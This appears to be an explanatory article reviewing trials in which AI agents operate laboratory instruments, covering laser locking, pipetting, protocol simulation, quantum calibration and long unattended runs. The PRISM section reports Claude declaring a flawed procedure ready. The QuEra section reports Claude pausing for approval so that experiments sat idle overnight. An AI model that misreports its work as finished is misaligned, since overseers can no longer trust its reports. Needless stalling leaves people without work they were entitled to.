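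The testbed was in a busy laboratory, and over several weeks the laser changed modes on its own 43 times and recovered each time without help. Those faults are more realistic than the induced ones, but 43 successes out of 43 are compatible with a true rate as low as 92%. It is also unclear what caused the recoveries, because *Holding the Light* describes them as automatic, while the press release attributes them to the AI agent. Since the program was under development during the pilot, the 43 cases should not be added to the 700 as further trials of the final version.

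### Months or weeks, tenfold or fivefold

QuEra also had Claude improve the quality of the lock by tuning the 12 settings of its feedback loop. Here, and on the history of the earlier script, the published accounts differ. elmerdata.ai noticed the first two of these differences:

| | QuEra's own account | Case study published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the earlier script | Two to three weeks | Several months |
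| Improvement from tuning | Residual frequency noise fell by a factor of five | Error signal fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, about tenfold |
| Amount of tuning | About 12,500 evaluations | 363 experiments in 16 hours |

Neither account explains the discrepancy, though the months may be calendar time and the weeks working time. The difference matters because QuEra says the pilot itself took weeks to set up. The agent's program was far better than the script, and if the script took several months, the agent probably saved development time too. If the script took only three weeks, it may not have. The clearest saving came afterwards, when the agent found settings for a second laser wavelength in one unattended night, a job that QuEra says normally takes weeks.

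The two noise figures may both be right, since they measure different things. The figure in millivolts measures the error signal the agent was trying to reduce, which can improve more than the laser itself does. To check for this, QuEra had a specialist retune the same laser from scratch without seeing the agent's settings, and measured both results with an instrument outside the feedback loop.

Across most of the measured band, the agent's settings and those from the specialist's fresh attempt performed indistinguishably. But the specialist's settings left a resonance near 220 kilohertz, where the feedback loop added noise, and the agent's settings suppressed it about a thousandfold. Largely because of this, a measure related to the laser's linewidth, the spread of its frequencies, improved from 58 kilohertz with the specialist's settings to 21 with the agent's, a factor of 2.8. The measurement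 was independent of the optimisation but not of QuEra, which has a commercial interest in the result.

The laser also kept its lock throughout a 19-hour test with the new settings. Before tuning, it lost lock 1.6 times an hour when unattended, which would mean about 30 times in 19 hours. The difference is too large to be chance, but one night cannot show whether the settings will work as well over a season of changing temperatures.

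Unlike the recovery program, the tuning process ran with the model in the loop. If a setting broke the lock, the system detected this and reversed the change. Claude often stopped to wait for approval before actions it considered slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. It also found that Claude could not diagnose hardware faults.

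### Bubbles, foam and other physical faults

The same weakness was more obvious at Genentech, which tried the BCA protein assay described at the beginning. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for bovine serum albumin, a protein often used as a standard. It tried several and compared each result with an expert's transfer on the same plate, then settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein. Genentech's automation experts considered both values reasonable for their equipment, but the remaining error was about 11 times larger for the protein (0.181 against 0.016).

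Claude recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid, but not from bubbles, which change how much liquid the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that find the liquid's surface and distort the final optical reading. Claude made the bubbles worse by retrying in the same well with different settings. This would have been sensible for a temporary software fault, but here it stirred the protein solution.

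After the researchers explained the cause and told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, it followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as a reusable procedure. The trial shows that Claude could use a correct diagnosis it was given, but not that it would recognise the next unfamiliar physical fault, such as a partly blocked tip.

Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes software for automated biology, used MHS to test a Californian creek for pollution. When a camera detected bubbles in a reagent, the system proposed spinning the sample in a centrifuge. In Anthropic's account, as reported by elmerdata.ai, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan adds that the system asked a person over Slack to carry the sample to the centrifuge and back, so the recovery was not fully automatic.

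Automata (2026), another laboratory automation company, demonstrated a recovery without such help. When a robotic arm could not find a rack of tubes, Automata's software sent the problem to Claude, which used bench cameras to locate the rack in a centrifuge and proposed moving it to the scanner. The company's scheduler checked the proposal, changed the plan and continued the run. Automata says misplaced equipment accounts for roughly 80% of its arm-related errors, so this ability would be useful. But the company describes only one example and gives no success rate. A missing rack is also easier to see than the wrong volume of a clear liquid.

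Physical effects can distort an experiment's results even without a fault. Tetsuwan measured 9,143 dispenses to improve its predictions of pipetting precision and found that evaporation at the edges of the plates caused about a third of the variation. After corrections, its predictions were about 12% better than the manufacturer's specification. The details are less certain, because Tetsuwan reports that its model won 33 of 45 comparisons, with a p-value of about 0.003, while Anthropic reports 31 wins and a p-value of 0.001. Fewer wins should give a higher p-value, so Anthropic's figures cannot both be right for an ordinary sign test.

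### Connecting the machines

Most of the other MHS pilots mainly saved time on integration. The Carnegie Mellon team needed about eight hours to write the drivers for its three mismatched machines and its cameras, and the software to coordinate them. A vendor typically needs several weeks for such a project, though no vendor did this one for comparison.

The team then induced six faults:

- a missing plate
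- a rotated plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
- a device that did not respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six faults before anything moved. This is the right kind of test, but six cases prove very little. A system that blocks only 61% of such faults would stop six out of six about 5% of the time. Each fault occurred once, and all were present before the run began, so the test does not cover faults that arise during a run, such as a plate slipping while the arm is carrying it. It also does not show how often the checks would stop a run that should go ahead.

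The agent next measured a dose-response curve, using a coloured dye in place of a drug. At the highest concentrations the signal saturated, and R², a measure of how closely a curve fits the data, fell below 0.9. Without human intervention, the agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result. Buntz reports Anthropic's estimate that such experiments went about three times faster than before.

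The agent had discretion here, since it judged the data, used up a plate and changed the experiment. The team had designed the workflow to allow this, and an expert would probably have done the same. With a real drug, though, a poor fit might mean the drug behaves unexpectedly, so the laboratory should keep the data from every plate the agent rejects.

At Janelia, Virginie Ruetten had been running a microscope with seven programs from different suppliers, started in a fixed order. MHS and its shared memory replaced them, and adding a camera now takes minutes instead of several days. At the University of Washington, the doctoral student Zihao Song connected six instruments in less than a week, after abandoning earlier attempts that had taken weeks.

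Song's agent also monitors a qPCR machine, which copies DNA in cycles of heating and cooling while it measures fluorescence. Anthropic says the agent stops the reaction at the right moment. According to elmerdata.ai, the agent recognises the pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop, then acts on the answer.

Agents can also write connecting software without MHS. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 connect to a robot dog's camera and lidar sensor, detect a beach ball and complete two related tasks. Claude averaged about 12 minutes over three trials. In the original experiment, a team of people using Claude needed 264 minutes for the same five tasks, and a team without Claude did not finish them all. Setup was much faster, but this is little evidence of how well the dog would then do a job on its own.

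There is even less evidence from factories. Anthropic's announcement says that Doosan Robotics is testing MHS on robotic arms, including for quality checks, and that Universal Robots plans to support it. The announcement gives no results for either company.

### Protocols checked before they run

A laboratory can also have a model write a procedure, then check it and run it without further decisions by the model. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Argonne National Laboratory. Language-model agents find a procedure on the web, plan the steps and criticise the plan. A model then translates the plan into robot commands, which run first in a simulated copy of the laboratory. If the simulated arm hits something or finds no plate to pick up, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again. Finally, a researcher checks the science.

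Most of the models needed the simulation. When asked for a procedure for PCR, which copies DNA, five of the six, all except GPT-5, left out the steps to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting a plate on their first attempt. On a real bench, the arm could have driven the plate into a closed lid. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's procedure eventually passed the simulation without the step that peels the seal off the plate, and the human reviewer caught the omission.

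Asking a model to check its own work was not enough. Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that put two plates in the reader at once. After several reviews, Claude had fixed that conflict and declared the procedure ready, but the plan still inserted plates into closed machines. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but independent checks remain useful because a simple simulation always detects the error that Claude missed.

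One generated PCR procedure ran on real robots with no human action between steps. The test wells showed strong amplification, the controls stayed at baseline, and the readings were consistent with those from the same assay done by hand. A second procedure, for the Cell Painting imaging assay, ran only in simulation because the laboratory lacked a plate washer and a suitable microscope. The one successful physical run shows that the process from web page to result can work, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it does.

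GPT-5's perfect scores also call for caution. In the planning test, Hsu and colleagues used one of GPT-5's own procedures as the reference, after a biologist had approved it. GPT-5 therefore could not lose marks in that condition, while another model might have lost some for a valid procedure that differed from the reference.

PRISM would not have prevented Genentech's problem, because its simulation includes no liquids, chemistry or biology. Other systems have trouble even producing executable protocols. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a study in which agents could call the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory. Of the 607 protocols the agents submitted, experts judged only 24.9% executable.

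### Experiments with the model in the loop

Some experiments require decisions along the way because each result determines the next measurement. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an AI system called k-agents on such experiments at Oxford, using three qubits of a 16-qubit superconducting processor. Qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer, and operating them requires carefully calibrated microwave pulses. In k-agents, one model chooses the next experiment and others inspect the resulting plots.

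The hardest task was to find a pulse frequency and amplitude that would make two qubits interact. Cao and colleagues gave the agents their own rules of thumb, such as increasing the amplitude after a success, and allowed up to 100 experiments. The agents found working settings in three hours. The researchers compared these with a map from a separate overnight scan, which the agents had not seen. Using the model cost less than $5. The agents then used their calibrations to produce an entangled state of three qubits.

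Cao and colleagues describe the performance as human-level, but the scan checked the answer without timing the agent against an expert. They also point out that mistakes on this equipment do little harm, because a failed calibration can be repeated. An operator could stop the whole program but not pause it to correct one step, which would be a more serious limitation in a laboratory working with a scarce sample.

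A more recent trial used a stronger model and a chip that nobody had measured before. Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Case Study*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol access to the control software of a quantum laboratory at MIT. The MIT researchers ran the experiments, and staff at OpenAI, which makes the model, advised on the agent and commented on the text. The agent had to complete 40 measurements on four fixed-frequency qubits, and researchers stepped in to improve four of them. Completing 90 per cent of the measurements without intervention is a good result, but they all came from one chip, so it's hard to know what rate to expect on another chip.

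A qubit with an adjustable frequency caused more trouble because its signal was faint. The agent first gave up on getting a good fit and later accepted an inadequate scan. The researcher had to suggest settings and point out that part of the signal had probably moved outside the scanned range. The agent then set up an automated loop that took 200 measurements over 12 hours. It monitored the loop overnight and investigated some of the failures, while the laboratory's ordinary software changed the settings from point to point. Zhu and Cai similarly observe that schedulers, calibrated instruments and specialised error handling supply much of the autonomy in autonomous laboratories generally.

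Yankelevich and colleagues found that the agent usually took longer than an experienced researcher and often missed obvious physical causes of failures. It saved people time mainly by working at night or while they did something else. Finding the right instructions and background material for the agent had taken several months, so a laboratory that wants similar results should allow for that work.

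Other trials from autumn 2026 also depended on human corrections. *HERA* (2026) tested an agent on devices made of atomically thin materials and reports that, after two corrections to its measurement protocol, the agent found and characterised superconductivity by itself. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), an operator trained an agent like an apprentice and gradually let it act without asking permission. The agent's final run produced a stable microscope tip that could resolve single atoms, but it needed two messages from the operator. One correction concerned a command that made each shake of the tip much longer than the agent had intended.

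An agent with less freedom may need less supervision. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), a fixed procedure failed to analyse 20 of 203 spectra from a series of gallium oxide films. The agent could adjust certain fitting settings within limits, or report that no reliable value existed. It obtained values for 16 of the 20 spectra and reported that the other four had no reliable value. This agent only analysed data, but the option of giving no answer would be just as useful for an agent that operates equipment.

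### Faster setup and greater autonomy

The trials gave agents very different amounts of control:

| Trial | Who measured, and against what | What the agent decided | What people did | Model running during operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra, recovery | QuEra; the old script and manual recovery | How to write the program | Set limits and the test, reviewed the work | No |
| QuEra, tuning | QuEra; a specialist's settings | Which settings to try | Set limits, made the separate comparison | Yes |
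| Genentech | Genentech; an expert's transfer | Pipetting speeds, responses to errors | Diagnosed the bubbles | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon | The university team; usual integration times and earlier experiments | Whether to repeat the test, and at what concentration | Designed the workflow, induced the faults | Yes |
| PRISM | Argonne; the same assay done by hand | The procedure | Reviewed the science | No |
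| Oxford | The university team; an overnight scan | The next experiment and its settings | Supplied procedures, rules of thumb and example plots | Yes |
| MIT | MIT, with advice from OpenAI; researchers' usual times | Measurement settings, whether results were acceptable | Supplied instructions, improved 4 of 40 measurements | Yes |

In every row, the people who reported the result had also built the system or taken part in the trial. Most results had some kind of comparison, but only QuEra reported hundreds of trials on physical equipment with a fixed version of the software. Its 99.3% is a good estimate of one program's reliability on one testbed. It doesn't measure Claude's reliability, because Claude made no decisions during the test.

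Integration time and autonomy can also improve separately. Janelia's new camera takes minutes to connect whether a person or an agent operates the microscope. The MIT laboratory already had software that controlled its instruments, so the benefit came from letting the agent choose and judge measurements. Carnegie Mellon reported both kinds of gain, but it is unclear how much of its threefold speed-up came from the connections and how much from the agent's decisions. The team could find out by running the same connected equipment with a fixed script and comparing its speed with the agent's.

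### What happened in longer runs

A one-night trial will miss many of the problems that build up over weeks. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes Pupavision, a small camera instrument that photographs fruit flies as they develop. One run began on 5 June 2026, lasted 26 days and produced about 3,580 images. The agent was logged out for 11 of those days, but the camera kept working because the image-capture software did not depend on the agent.

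The researchers had learned this from an earlier failure. Image capture once relied on a live-stream service, and when someone stopped the service during unrelated work, nothing restarted it. The experiment lost 51 hours of images before anyone noticed. The instrument now has a separate capture program and regularly sends a message that the camera is working. If the message doesn't arrive, the researcher knows to check, even if the agent has crashed too. The 26 days are therefore good evidence that the capture system works, but not that an agent worked for 26 days.

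Long runs also need a rule for handling unexpected faults. The system in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) automatically handles the device errors it recognises. Repeated trouble trips a safeguard, which resets only when a person takes responsibility for the robot's deck or a later run succeeds. If the campaign crashes or restarts, the system marks every unfinished run as failed, with an explanation, so that nobody mistakes a half-finished plate for a completed one.

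Agents that learn during a long project are harder to test, because a later run may go better for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *LabApprentice* tests a robot agent that keeps and revises its own code while it operates ordinary laboratory instruments. To address this problem, the researchers included runs that started with no saved code, changed the bench between runs and used instruments to verify each step. A laboratory could use the same method for the protein assay by comparing an agent that has its notes on foam with one that starts without them, then giving both a reagent they have never handled.
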